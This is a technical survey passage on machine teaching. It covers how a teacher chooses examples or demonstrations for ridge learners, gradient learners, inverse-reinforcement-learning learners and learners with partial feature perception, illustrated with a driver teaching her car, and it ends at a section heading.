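The error depends on the distance between the students' smallest and largest penalties, not on the number of students. It shrinks as the teacher adds examples and $s$ grows. If no input is larger than 1 and the penalty is known only to lie between 1 and 2, she needs 49 examples, each labelled about 1.03, to bring the error down to 0.01. If she knew the penalty exactly, she would need one example. If she knew only that it was at most 2 and insisted on true labels, she would need 198. Widening the range to between 1 and 10 raises the 49 to 445.

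Zhu and colleagues also propose that the teacher aim for a small average error instead, which requires a probability for each possible penalty. If all values between 1 and 2 are equally likely and she minimises the average squared error, the best label at $x = 1$ is about 2.43, almost the same as before. The two aims give clearly different labels when one value is much more likely. If the driver is 90 per cent sure that the penalty is 1 and otherwise expects 2, the best label is about 2.05. The car's error is then about 0.02 in the likely case and 0.32 in the unlikely one. In a fleet of a thousand cars, a hundred would follow much too closely, and the other cars' errors would not offset that. Minimising the average might be acceptable for tasks where errors can offset one another.

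Zhu, Liu and Lopes also allow the teacher to divide the class into groups and give each group its own lesson. If the learners' penalties fill the range from 1 to 2 and the error may be at most 0.01, the teacher needs 21 groups with one example each, so 21 examples instead of 49. The first group covers penalties from 1 to about 1.04. A teacher with a single learner would have to know the learner's penalty to within a range about that wide to achieve the same accuracy with one example at $x = 1$.

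### Asking the learner

The driver can get this precision by asking. She shows the car (1, 2) and asks what gap it would keep at speed 1. The answer must be $2/(1+\lambda)$, so if the car answers 0.67, its penalty is 2. Her label exceeds the true gap by 1, and the total excess must be 2, so she shows (1, 2) again. The car now computes $4/(2+2) = 1$.

If the car's answers are noisy, she has to ask more than once. An answer that is off by 0.05 shifts her estimate of the penalty by about 0.2. Asking about higher speeds helps, because the same noise shifts the estimate less there. Zhu and colleagues suggest alternating between teaching and asking.

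Wang, Wu and Goodman (2022), in *Know Thy Student*, tested such a teacher on simulated ridge learners. In each round, the teacher picks a possible penalty, trains the learner on the right example for that penalty, and asks for a prediction. It then compares the prediction with what a learner with that penalty would have predicted, and uses the difference to choose the next penalty to try. After five rounds, the learners' predictions had very little error. Teachers who picked a penalty at random did worse as the range of possible penalties widened, which fits the formula for a wrong guess.

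Wang and colleagues also compared teaching with ordinary learning from a fixed set of 100 examples. With a penalty of 1, the two did about equally well, but with a penalty of 50, only the taught learner recovered the right model. For support vector machines on easily separated classes, whether the teacher asked, guessed or was absent made no difference, because changing the penalty barely moved the boundary. When the classes overlapped, the results were inconclusive.

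The ridge result was obtained under easy conditions, since the data had no added noise and the teacher already knew everything about the learner except one number. If she had been wrong about the form of the algorithm, the learner's answers could have misled her. Suppose the driver's car instead computes the least-squares estimate and always subtracts 4/3. After (1, 2) it also answers 0.67, so the driver concludes that the penalty is 2. When she shows the example again, the car's estimate stays at 0.67, but she will notice her mistake only if she asks for the estimate a second time.

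The learner can also correct for the teacher's mistake if it knows what she assumed. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the teacher shows (1, 2) because she thinks the learner's penalty is 1, when it is really 2. The learner first computes what a learner with penalty 1 would have concluded, which is $2/(1+1) = 1$. It then replaces the example with (1, 3), which the teacher would have shown had she known the penalty was 2, and its own algorithm returns 1. A learner that took her for an honest teacher would instead read (1, 2) as a true example and conclude that $\theta$ is 2.

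### Errors that grow with every example

A ridge learner uses all its examples at once. Many other learners change a little after each example, and if the teacher misjudges the size of these changes, her error can build up over a lesson. This is why misjudging the learning rate can do more harm than misjudging the learner's starting scores for the rules on its list, as Devidze and colleagues found. Their teacher shows only true examples, plans the lesson in advance and stops once she calculates that the learner's error is below a target $\varepsilon$.

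Suppose her estimate of each starting score is at most a fraction $\delta_1$ too low or $\delta_2$ too high. The learner's final error is then at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{1+\delta_2}{1-\delta_1}.$$

Her teaching set is also no larger than the one a fully informed teacher would use for the stricter target $\varepsilon(1-\delta_1)/(1+\delta_2)$. Each example multiplies the scores by the same factors in her calculation as in the learner, so the initial mistake does not grow. But a mistake about the learning rate $\eta$ affects her calculation again with every example that contradicts a wrong rule.

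Their proof uses a list of only two rules, one always right and the other always wrong. Suppose the teacher's target for the learner's error is 0.001, and she believes the learning rate is 0.5 when it is really 0.4. If both rules start with equal scores, she shows ten examples and expects the wrong rule's score to fall to $0.5^{10}$ (about 0.001) times the right rule's score. It actually falls to $0.6^{10}$ (about 0.006) times that score, so the learner's error is about six times her target but still small.

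Pushing the error up to one half takes a much longer lesson, 38 examples at these learning rates. The teacher will plan that many only if the learner initially scores the wrong rule about 275 million times as high as the right one. Devidze and colleagues' theorem is correct that such a task exists for any error in the learning rate, but it describes a learner extraordinarily biased toward the wrong rule. Even then, 14 more examples would bring the error below the target. This helps explain why their simulated teachers failed mainly by stopping at the wrong time.

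Devidze and colleagues point to a similar observation about learners that follow a gradient, and cite Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Classroom Teaching*. Such a learner moves its current estimate $w$ a little way towards each example. For the car and its one number, the rule is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,x\,(wx-y).$$

If the label is true, each example multiplies the difference between the learner's weight $w$ and the target $\theta$ by $1-\eta x^2$. A teacher who knows the learning rate $\eta$ can choose $x = 1/\sqrt{\eta}$ and bring the learner to the target in one step, without knowing the initial value of $w$.

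If the teacher believes $\eta$ is 0.5 and it is really 0.25, half the distance to the target remains after each example, and she just needs more examples. But if she believes it is 0.1 and it is really 0.25, each example multiplies the remaining error by $-1.5$, so the estimate overshoots and ends up further from the target each time. The distance grows like this whenever the true rate is more than twice her guess. With several weights, the learner's starting point matters too, because an example moves the estimate only along the direction of its inputs, and the teacher has to choose that direction. A wrong choice may waste an example, but it can't move the learner further away as long as $\eta$ times the squared length of the inputs is at most 2.

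Yeo and colleagues build the same limit into their teaching method, which shows one example at a time to a whole class. Learners can safely share examples of the most effective size if the fastest learning rate is at most twice the slowest. The teacher observes each student's current state before choosing the next example, and she still succeeds if her observation errors are small compared with the accuracy she wants. In a simulation with 300 students, such errors made the lesson longer, but it still took far fewer examples than teaching each student separately with perfect information.

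A second proof covers learning rates that vary at random from one step to the next. The teacher knows the average rate and how much the rates vary, and she sees the past rates and the students' current estimates. The number of rounds needed to bring the class's expected error below any target then grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The guarantee doesn't cover a teacher who is wrong about the average, as the driver was when she guessed 0.1.

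## Demonstrations that leave only equivalent reward functions

A driver who teaches her car a following distance has to get one number right. If she teaches it a reward function, she has more leeway, because many reward functions produce the same driving. She only has to rule out the weights that would make the car drive differently than it would with hers, and doesn't have to convey her exact weights. If she can do that, it doesn't matter how the car chooses among the remaining weights.

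Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method. Their learner perceives every feature the teacher cares about and infers the weights from demonstrations. Suppose the true weights are $w^*$, with best policy $\pi^*$, and the learner ends up with weights whose best policy is $\hat\pi$. The *policy loss* is

$$w^*\cdot\big(\mu(\pi^*)-\mu(\hat\pi)\big),$$

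the reward, by the teacher's standard, that the learner gives up by planning with its own weights. The teacher looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that keeps this loss below a limit. To bring it to zero, she tries to get the learner's weights into the *behavioural equivalence class* of her policy, which contains all the weights under which that policy is optimal.

### A town of six cells

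Brown and Niekum illustrate the class with a grid of six cells, which can stand for a small town.

| Home | School | A |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | **C** | **B** |

The car can move up, down, left or right. If it drives against the edge, it stays where it is, and the trip ends at home. The discount factor is 0.9. One cell is the street past the school, and the other five, including home, are ordinary. Suppose the driver's weights are −1 for an ordinary cell and −4 for the school. From A, the short way past the school gives her a total discounted reward of −(1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81) = −5.41. The way around through B, C and D gives her −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656), or about −4.10, so she drives around.

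The method first computes the driver's best policy and her feature expectations from each cell. The feature expectations are the discounted counts of ordinary and school cells on her way home.

| Starting cell | Home | D | C | B | A | School |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.439 | 4.095 | 0.9 |
| School | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of her choices then gives inequalities. If she takes action $a$ in state $s$, it must be at least as good as any other action $b$, so weights $w$ that explain the choice satisfy

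$$w\cdot\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,b)\big)\ge 0.$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ stands for the feature expectations of taking $a$ in $s$ and following her policy afterwards. At A she goes down to B, from where her totals are (3.439, 0). Had she gone left to the school, they would have been (0.9, 1). Writing $w_o$ and $w_s$ for the ordinary and the school weight, this gives

$$2.539\,w_o \ge w_s,$$

so the school must be at least 2.539 times as bad as an ordinary cell. She could also have stayed at A by driving against the edge. Her choice not to do so gives $w_o \le 0$, because with a positive weight she would gain by never going home.

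Each inequality cuts the space of weights in half along a line through zero, and the weights that satisfy all of them form a cone. The driver has three alternatives in each of five cells, which makes fifteen inequalities. Twelve reduce to $w_o \le 0$. The other three are $2.539\,w_o \ge w_s$ from A, $w_o \ge w_s$ from C, where she could have turned up to the school, and $0.1\,w_o \ge w_s$ from the school, where she could have stayed.

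The next step removes redundant inequalities, using a linear program to test in turn whether each one is implied by the others. Here $w_o \ge w_s$ is redundant, because it follows from adding $2.539\,w_o - w_s \ge 0$ to 1.539 times $-w_o \ge 0$. The inequality from the school cell follows in the same way, so only $2.539\,w_o \ge w_s$ and $w_o \le 0$ remain.

Finally, the method lists the possible demonstrations, one trip from each starting cell, and notes which of the remaining inequalities each trip enforces. It repeatedly picks the trip that enforces the most inequalities not yet enforced, until none are left. The trip from A enforces both inequalities, so one demonstration is enough. A trip from B would have shown only that $w_s \le w_o \le 0$. A car that learned from that trip might infer $w_o = -1$ and $w_s = -2$, and from A it would drive past the school, at a loss of about 1.31 to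 the driver.

Weights in the class are guaranteed to give zero loss if they lie strictly inside the cone, or if the learner requires the demonstrated actions to be better by some margin. Brown and Niekum claim that any weights in the class give zero loss unless the reward is the same in every state, but they overlook ties. For example, weights of 0 for ordinary cells and −1 for the school satisfy both inequalities, but a car with these weights has no reason to go home and may circle through the ordinary streets forever.

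They also describe the greedy choice as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest number of demonstrations. Taken literally, this would make the greedy set smaller than the smallest possible set. The factor comes from a related result, that for any fixed number of demonstrations, greedy selection covers at least 63 per cent as many inequalities as the best selection could. The standard guarantee for the size of the set is only that greedy selection needs at most about $1+\ln n$ times the minimum number of demonstrations to cover $n$ inequalities.

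### Covering inequalities or shrinking a volume

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) had already used these inequalities. Its teacher draws many random weight vectors, finds what share of them still satisfy all the inequalities, and adds the demonstration that reduces this share the most. In the town, with both weights between −1 and 1, a trip from B leaves 12.5 per cent of the vectors and a trip from A leaves 4.9 per cent.

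Cakmak and Lopes tested the method on four navigation tasks with three features. Learners who saw trips from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations as learners taught with the method in two tasks, and 8 times as many in the other two. The best starting points were those where two routes were nearly equally good, as at A, because the teacher's choice there shows how she trades one feature against another. In their web study, participants who were told this principle chose more informative demonstrations than those who weren't.

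Brown and Niekum point out that the share of surviving vectors is a poor guide to when to stop teaching. In the town it never falls below 4.9 per cent, so a teacher who waits for 4 per cent will never finish. If she sets the threshold too high, she may stop while the learner can still adopt bad weights. She can also stop too early if two actions are equally good and she shows both, because their inequalities combine into an equation. Hardly any random vector satisfies an equation exactly, so the estimated share drops to zero and teaching stops, even though with eight features one equation still leaves a seven-dimensional family of possible weights.

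Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids, each with 81 cells and eight features. Each demonstration was one action in one cell, and a Bayesian learner inferred the weights.

| How the teacher chose | Actions shown | Policy loss | Cells with a wrong action | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10,000 random vectors | 3.9 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 10 million random vectors | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
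| Set cover, redundant inequalities kept | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |
| At random from the best policy | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method failed mainly because it stopped too early. Even random demonstrations taught far better when there were about twice as many as the volume method used. Set cover and random choice can be compared more fairly, since they showed nearly the same number of actions. Wrong actions fell from 10 per cent with random choice to under 1 per cent with set cover, though the loss from random choice was already small.

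Because the set-cover teacher knows the target, Brown and Niekum also used it as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. On 100 random grids, a learner that asked about the states where it risked the greatest loss came close to the benchmark. A learner that asked about the states where it was least sure which action to take ended up no better than one that asked at random.

### A learner that expects informative demonstrations

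A learner can draw further conclusions if it believes that somebody chose its demonstrations to inform it. This is a reasonable belief about human teachers, since Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, found that people act differently when they are teaching a task than when they are only performing it. Brown and Niekum's learner scores a candidate reward function $R$ by

$$P(D\mid R)\;\propto\; e^{-\lambda\, g(D,R)}\prod_{(s,a)\in D}P(a\mid s,R).$$

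The product is the usual Bayesian score for how well the demonstrated actions suit $R$. To compute the gap $g$, the learner supposes that $R$ is the true reward, finds the best demonstrations for teaching it, and compares their informativeness with that of the actual demonstrations. $\lambda$ sets how strongly the learner trusts the teacher to choose good demonstrations.

Suppose the driver shows only the trip from B. A driver who minded the school as much as she does could have settled everything with one trip from A. If she minded it only mildly and would drive past it from A, no single trip would settle everything, and the one from B would be as good as any. A learner that reasons this way leans toward concluding that she minds the school only mildly. That conclusion would be wrong if she had started at B simply because her car was parked there.

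In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than the ordinary Bayesian one. But the set-cover method had chosen the demonstrations, so the learner's belief about its teacher was exactly right.

### What the teacher still has to know

The set-cover teacher doesn't need to know how her learner picks one weight vector from the cone. Brown and Niekum require only that the learner treat each demonstrated action as at least as good as the alternatives, and they prove that three common methods do so when demonstrations contain no errors. The teacher therefore relies only on the consistent set, but she computes it with her own transition probabilities, discount factor and features, which may differ from the learner's.

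Her inequalities also depend on what she would do after the demonstrated action. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, object that the learner could derive the same inequalities only if it knew her policy or could at least sample from it. If the car sees only the turn from A down to B, it might suppose that the driver enjoys ordinary streets and plans to keep driving. It can derive $w_o \le 0$ only if it knows that she is heading home, which the whole trip shows. In the experiment on random grids, single actions still taught the learner almost perfectly, so this problem may often be small.

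Researchers who choose demonstrations for people make similar assumptions. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes that the person knows everything about the decision process except the weights. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) still uses a demonstration's behavioural equivalence class to measure how much it conveys.

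Even a learner with the right model learns only how to behave in the town where it was taught. After the trip from A, the car may infer a school weight of −3, which is enough for it to drive perfectly there. Roadworks could then make the way around two cells longer. The detour would be worthwhile only if the school were at least 3.79 times as bad as an ordinary cell. The driver, whose school weight is −4, would still go around, but the car would drive past the school. No further demonstration in the original town could have prevented this, because −3 and −4 lead to the same best routes there.

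Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave this kind of ambiguity. Their teacher first chooses environments whose inequalities complement one another, then chooses feedback within each. In simulations, learners taught this way lost less reward in new environments than learners given the same amount of feedback spread uniformly.

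They also let the teacher compare whole trips, including bad ones. In the original town, the driver could tell the car that she would rather wait one step at A and then drive around than pass the school. Neither trip is optimal, so she would never demonstrate either, but the comparison shows that the school is at least 3.2 times as bad as an ordinary cell. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the weights more than comparisons did, because each demonstration implies many inequalities, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the weights more.

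### One lesson for several learners

Suppose the driver wants to teach two cars at once, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and one with 0.5. The second car gives less weight to the later part of a long detour, so it will take one to avoid a school that is only 1.375 times as bad as an ordinary cell. Whether the same lesson can teach both cars depends on the target.

| School weight (ordinary is −1) | Best route from A, discount 0.9 | Best route from A, discount 0.5 | Lesson that teaches both |
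|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | past the school | past the school | trips from A and C |
| −2 | past the school | around | none |
| −4 | around | around | trip from A |

In the last row, the cars draw different conclusions from the same trip because each uses its own discount factor to derive the inequality. Both still end up driving correctly, and a driver who assumed that both used 0.9 would do no harm. In the middle row, the short-sighted car wrongly infers from a trip past the school that the school is at most 1.375 times as bad. The far-sighted car also draws a false conclusion from a trip around the school. If the driver leaves A out, neither car learns what to do there.

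Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, give a similar example with different transition probabilities. A learner can go straight to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step, or take two moves to reach one that gives 2. For a second learner, the first of these two moves succeeds only with probability $p$ and must be repeated until it does. The longer route is still better for this learner if $p > (1-\gamma)/\gamma$. To learn from the same demonstrations as the first learner, it must therefore succeed more than one time in nine with a discount factor of 0.9, and more than two times in three with a discount factor of 0.6.

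They conclude that one lesson can teach two learners only if the same policy is optimal for both, but the learners only have to agree in the states that the teacher needs to show. Suppose a van is too tall for a gate between the school and home. From the school, the van has to go down to C, while the car goes left. Their optimal policies therefore differ, but when the school weight is −4, the trip from A teaches both of them to drive correctly from every cell.

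Lopes and Melo also claimed the converse in their preprint, that learners with the same optimal policy can always be taught with the same lesson. This is true if each state has a single best action and the teacher demonstrates all of them. A shorter lesson may be enough for only one of the learners. For example, a trip from C is enough for a van that cannot turn from A into the school street, but not for a car that can.

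When no common lesson works, the teacher may accept some loss. Suppose two learners differ only in their transition probabilities and both adopt the policy that is best for learner $A$. Melo and Lopes bound the difference between the rewards they achieve by

$$\|v_A-v_B\|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|P_A-P_B\|\,\|\bar v\|.$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ list each learner's expected discounted reward from every state, $\bar v$ is their average, and $P_A$ and $P_B$ contain the transition probabilities under the shared policy. Melo and Lopes measure these differences by Euclidean length, but their proof is only guaranteed to hold if $\|\cdot\|$ means the largest absolute entry of a vector, or the largest row sum of absolute values in a matrix.

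The bound is often too loose to help. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no learner's total discounted reward can exceed 10. If the two learners' transition probabilities differ by 5 percentage points on each of two outcomes, the bound can be as high as 9. The bound also compares learner $B$ with learner $A$ rather than with the best $B$ could have achieved. Applying the same argument to $B$'s own best policy limits $B$'s loss, but the resulting bound is roughly twice as large.

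Melo and Lopes propose two practical methods. In the first, the teacher shows the whole class the examples that every learner needs, then gives each learner the rest separately. The second searches for a single lesson that minimises the sum of the learners' squared losses. They tested both methods on random tasks and on a model of toothbrushing in which one learner cannot hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time.

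| Lesson | Toothbrushing: examples per state | Average loss | Random tasks: examples per state | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each learner | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Shared part, then separate | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Single, designed for learner A | 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Single, designed for learner B | 0.3 | 17.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Single, best compromise | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

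A teacher can use the same examples to teach a class of ridge learners with different penalties as accurately as she likes, provided she gives enough of them. But when learners infer rewards from demonstrations, more examples don't help if two learners need different actions in a state she has to show. To check for such a conflict, she must know each learner's transition probabilities and discount factor, which Melo and Lopes concede may be unrealistic, especially when the learners are people.

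Ignoring a difference between two learners can harm one much more than the other. In another test, a far-sighted learner had a discount factor of 0.9 and a short-sighted learner had one of 0.01. The short-sighted learner suffered no measurable loss from the lesson designed for the far-sighted one, because it gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next step. The far-sighted learner suffered an average loss of 3.6 from the lesson designed for the short-sighted one.

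## A learner who perceives only some of the features that matter

Brown and Niekum's teacher can let her learner pick any weights from the cone because the learner perceives every feature she cares about. Haug and colleagues drop this condition. Their learner knows its position well enough to follow any policy, but it judges positions by only some of the teacher's features. The teacher sees the features $\phi(s)$ and the learner sees $A\phi(s)$, where the matrix $A$ is the learner's *worldview*. In the simplest case, each row of $A$ picks out one of the teacher's features. A row can also combine several, like a sensor that measures only the sum of two quantities.

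The teacher knows $A$ but not the learning algorithm. If she demonstrates a policy $\pi^T$, she can assume only that the learner will find a policy $\pi^L$ with $A\mu(\pi^L) \approx A\mu(\pi^T)$.

### The best behaviour is not the safest lesson

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
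| Does the learner perceive it? | no | no | yes | no | no |

The learner is equally likely to start in any cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. At either end it can only turn back. Each cell has its own feature, which equals 1 when the learner is there and 0 otherwise, and the learner perceives only the feature of the middle cell.

The best policy goes right until it reaches cell 5 and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, which earns 0.75 a step in the long run. If the teacher demonstrates it, the learner registers only how soon and how often the teacher passes through the middle. The mirror-image policy, which goes left and then alternates between cells 1 and 2, passes through the middle just as soon and as often, but it earns −0.75 a step, the worst possible in this corridor. So the optimal demonstration fits both the best policy and the worst, and the teacher cannot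 influence which one the learner adopts.

Haug and colleagues point out that a teacher can teach better by demonstrating a worse policy. Suppose the teacher goes to cell 3, in the middle, and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, for a reward of 0.25 per step. To match her, the learner has to be in the middle at every other step, but it can spend the steps in between on either side. The worst it can do is alternate between cells 2 and 3, for −0.25 per step.

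There is a safer lesson than this one, and they don't claim otherwise. The teacher can demonstrate a policy that never returns to the middle. It stays on the left if it starts in cell 1 or 2, and otherwise it stays on the right. A learner that matches this policy must also stay on the side where it starts, and it has a choice only when it starts in the middle.

| Demonstrated policy | Average reward per step | Worst average that fits | Worst discounted total that fits ($\gamma = 0.9$) |
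|---|---|---|---|
| Go right, alternate between 4 and 5 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −6.20 |
| Go to the middle, alternate between 3 and 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −2.09 |
| Never return to the middle | 0.15 | −0.15 | −1.33 |

No demonstration can guarantee this learner more than −1.33. Whenever a policy fits a demonstration, its mirror image fits too, so the worst result is always the negative of the best. The best result is smallest when the demonstrator spends as little time as possible in the middle, as in the last row. To guarantee a positive reward, the teacher has to change what the learner perceives.

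### The teaching risk

Some differences between two policies are invisible to the learner. They are the vectors $v$ with $Av = 0$, which can be called its blind directions. In the corridor, any exchange of time between cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 is a blind direction. Haug and colleagues scale the true weights $w^*$ to length one and define the teaching risk as

$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\; \|v\| \le 1} w^* \cdot v .$$

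The risk is the length of the part of $w^*$ that lies in the blind directions. It is 0 if the learner perceives everything that affects the reward and 1 if it perceives nothing that does. The corridor's weights have length $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$ before scaling. The only cell the learner perceives has a weight of 0, so the risk is 1.

The teacher can lower the risk by adding features. If she adds the feature for cell 5, the weights that remain in blind directions are −1, −0.5 and 0.5, and the risk falls to $\sqrt{1.5/2.5} \approx 0.775$. Adding the features for cells 1, 2 and 4 in turn lowers it to 0.447, 0.316 and 0.

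The risk limits how much reward the learner can lose. Suppose that, as far as the learner can perceive, its feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's. Haug and colleagues prove that

$$\big|w^* \cdot (\mu(\pi^T) - \mu(\pi^L))\big| \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} + \rho \cdot \mathrm{diam}.$$

Here $\mathrm{diam}$ is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales the length of a vector with no blind part.

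The proof splits the difference $d = \mu(\pi^T) - \mu(\pi^L)$ into a part $p$ that the learner can perceive and a perpendicular part $b$ that it cannot. The reward gap is at most $|w^* \cdot p| + |w^* \cdot b|$.

- Since $w^*$ has length one, $|w^* \cdot p|$ is at most $\|p\|$. The matrix $A$ turns $b$ into zero, so $Ap = Ad$, which is shorter than $\varepsilon$. Because $A$ scales $p$ by at least $\sigma$, the length of $p$ is less than $\varepsilon/\sigma$.
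- By the definition of the risk, $|w^* \cdot b|$ is at most $\rho\,\|b\|$. The blind part is no longer than $d$ itself, and $d$ is no longer than $\mathrm{diam}$.

Adding the two limits gives the bound.

The term with $\sigma$ matters when two sensors report nearly the same thing. Suppose the teacher gives the corridor learner a sensor that reports the middle cell plus one hundredth of cell 5. In principle, the learner can subtract the two readings and recover cell 5, so the risk falls to 0.775, as it would with a clean sensor for cell 5. But $\sigma$ is then only about 0.007, so the bound multiplies any matching error by about 140. A teacher who looks only at the risk would rate this sensor as highly as the clean one.

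### Why the bound is loose in the corridor

With $\gamma = 0.9$, one can work out every policy's feature expectations and compare the bound with the true gaps. The table gives rewards on the corridor's original scale for a learner that matches perfectly ($\varepsilon = 0$).

| Cells perceived | Teaching risk | Bound on the gap | Largest gap for any demonstration | Largest gap for the optimal demonstration |
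|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 13.12 | 12.41 | 12.41 |
| 3, 5 | 0.775 | 10.16 | 4.19 | 0 |
| 3, 5, 1 | 0.447 | 5.87 | 4.19 | 0 |
| 3, 5, 1, 2 | 0.316 | 4.15 | 0 | 0 |
| all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is nearly exact at first and far too high later, because it allows for differences that no two policies can have. The discounts add up to 10, so the learner's discounted time in the five cells always adds up to 10. If two policies spend the same discounted time in each of four cells, they must also spend the same in the fifth, so the feature for cell 4 adds no information.

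The feature for cell 1 doesn't add anything either. Every move is between an odd-numbered cell and an even-numbered one, so the total time in cells 1, 3 and 5 is also the same for every policy. A learner that matches the teacher on cells 3 and 5 therefore matches her on cell 1.

Haug and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the transition probabilities, so she could exclude blind directions in which no two policies differ. The risk values would then be 1, 0.447, 0.447, 0 and 0. A teacher using this corrected measure would add cell 5 and then cell 2 or 4, finishing after two features instead of four.

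The last column also shows that the safest demonstration changes with the learner's worldview, so the teacher has to reconsider what to demonstrate each time she adds a feature. Once the learner perceives cell 5, only the optimal policy reaches that cell as soon and as often as the optimal demonstration does, so the demonstration that was the most dangerous of the three is now completely safe. If the teacher kept alternating between cells 3 and 4, which was the better choice before, the learner could still end up on the wrong side of the middle and fall 4.19 short of her.

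### When optimal behaviour looks like a mistake

A corridor learner that perceives only the middle cell and uses inverse reinforcement learning can't find a useful reward function that explains the optimal demonstration. If the middle cell had a positive weight, the teacher should have returned there more often, and if it had a negative weight, she should have avoided it when she started on the left. Only a weight of zero fits, and that makes every policy optimal.

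Haug and colleagues state this as a general result. If the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal for every reward function the learner can express. (They must mean every reward function except those that treat all policies alike.) They assume that the set of feature expectations is solid and has a smooth boundary, so each point on the boundary is optimal for only one direction of weights. If part of that direction is invisible to the learner, some point inside the set looks identical to the optimal one. From an interior point, the learner can improve in any direction it perceives.

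The smoothness assumption is false for the finite problems they study. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper, states that the discounted frequencies with which policies take each action in each state form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which choose one fixed action in each state. Feature expectations are weighted sums of these frequencies, so they form a polytope too. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) describes the same structure for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In the corridor, the two fixed totals confine the polytope to three of the five dimensions, so it isn't solid.

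At a corner, many weight vectors make the same policy optimal. They form the cone that Brown and Niekum call the behavioural equivalence class. The optimal policy looks optimal to the learner if this cone contains any weights that use only features the learner perceives. For example, a corridor learner that perceives cells 3 and 5 can put a weight of 1 on cell 5 and 0 on cell 3, which makes the teacher's policy optimal. The demonstration looks perfect to this learner even though the teaching risk is 0.775, which contradicts the general result.

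A second theorem of Haug and colleagues doesn't depend on smoothness. It says that for some weights $w_L$ of length one, the optimal policy falls short of the best policy, in the learner's view, by at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{diam} \cdot \|A\| \cdot \rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. The theorem is useful only when the risk is small. For the learner that perceives cells 3 and 5, the limit is about 10, although no policy's discounted time in cell 5 exceeds another's by more than 4.1, and the true shortfall is zero. The theorem also says only that suitable weights exist, and the learner may settle on others.

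If none of the learner's reward functions explains the demonstrations, the learner may conclude that it lacks a feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which a robot estimates how well its known features explain a person's corrections. But a poor fit could also mean that the person made a mistake, and a good fit doesn't rule out missing features. The learner that perceives cells 3 and 5 can explain the optimal demonstration perfectly even though it can't perceive three of the four cells that affect the reward.

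### Choosing which features to teach

Haug and colleagues use the teaching risk to choose which features to teach. In each round, the teacher checks whether the learner's true reward is close enough to that of her own policy, and stops if it is. Otherwise, she teaches the learner the feature from a fixed list that lowers the risk the most, and the learner trains again on her demonstrations with its enlarged worldview. She also stops once she has taught the maximum number of features.

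The method chooses each feature by its immediate benefit alone, so it can miss features that are useful only in combination. Suppose the reward depends only on the distance to a cyclist. One sensor reports this distance plus ten times the engine temperature, and another reports the engine temperature. Alone, the first lowers the risk from 1 to 0.995 and the second doesn't lower it at all, but together they bring it to zero. A teacher who can add only two sensors would start with any other sensor that lowers the risk to 0.9 by itself, and could then no longer add both of these.

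The experiments tested the method on square grids divided into blocks, with one feature for each block. In a 10-by-10 grid with 25 blocks, a few blocks had high rewards, a few were obstacles with large penalties, and the rest were worth almost nothing. The learner began each of 100 runs with a random five-dimensional worldview. In most runs, the teacher first added the feature for one of two high-reward blocks or one of two obstacles. This makes sense because the risk depends on the size of a weight, not its sign.

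In another experiment, Haug and colleagues used grids of 20 by 20 cells with 100 blocks and random rewards. For each worldview size from 1 to 100 dimensions, they drew five random worldviews and trained a learner on optimal demonstrations with a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. They measured relative performance, which is 0 for the worst policy and 1 for the best. Performance varied less as the risk fell, as the bound suggests. But learners often did well even at a fairly high risk, which Haug and colleagues take as evidence that the bound is too pessimistic in general.

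Haug and colleagues also compared discount factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and found that learners coped better with a high risk when the discount factor was high. They explain that a patient learner only needs to know of one good place, even a distant one, while an impatient learner has to recognise the good places nearby.

### Simulating the learner or measuring what it cannot perceive

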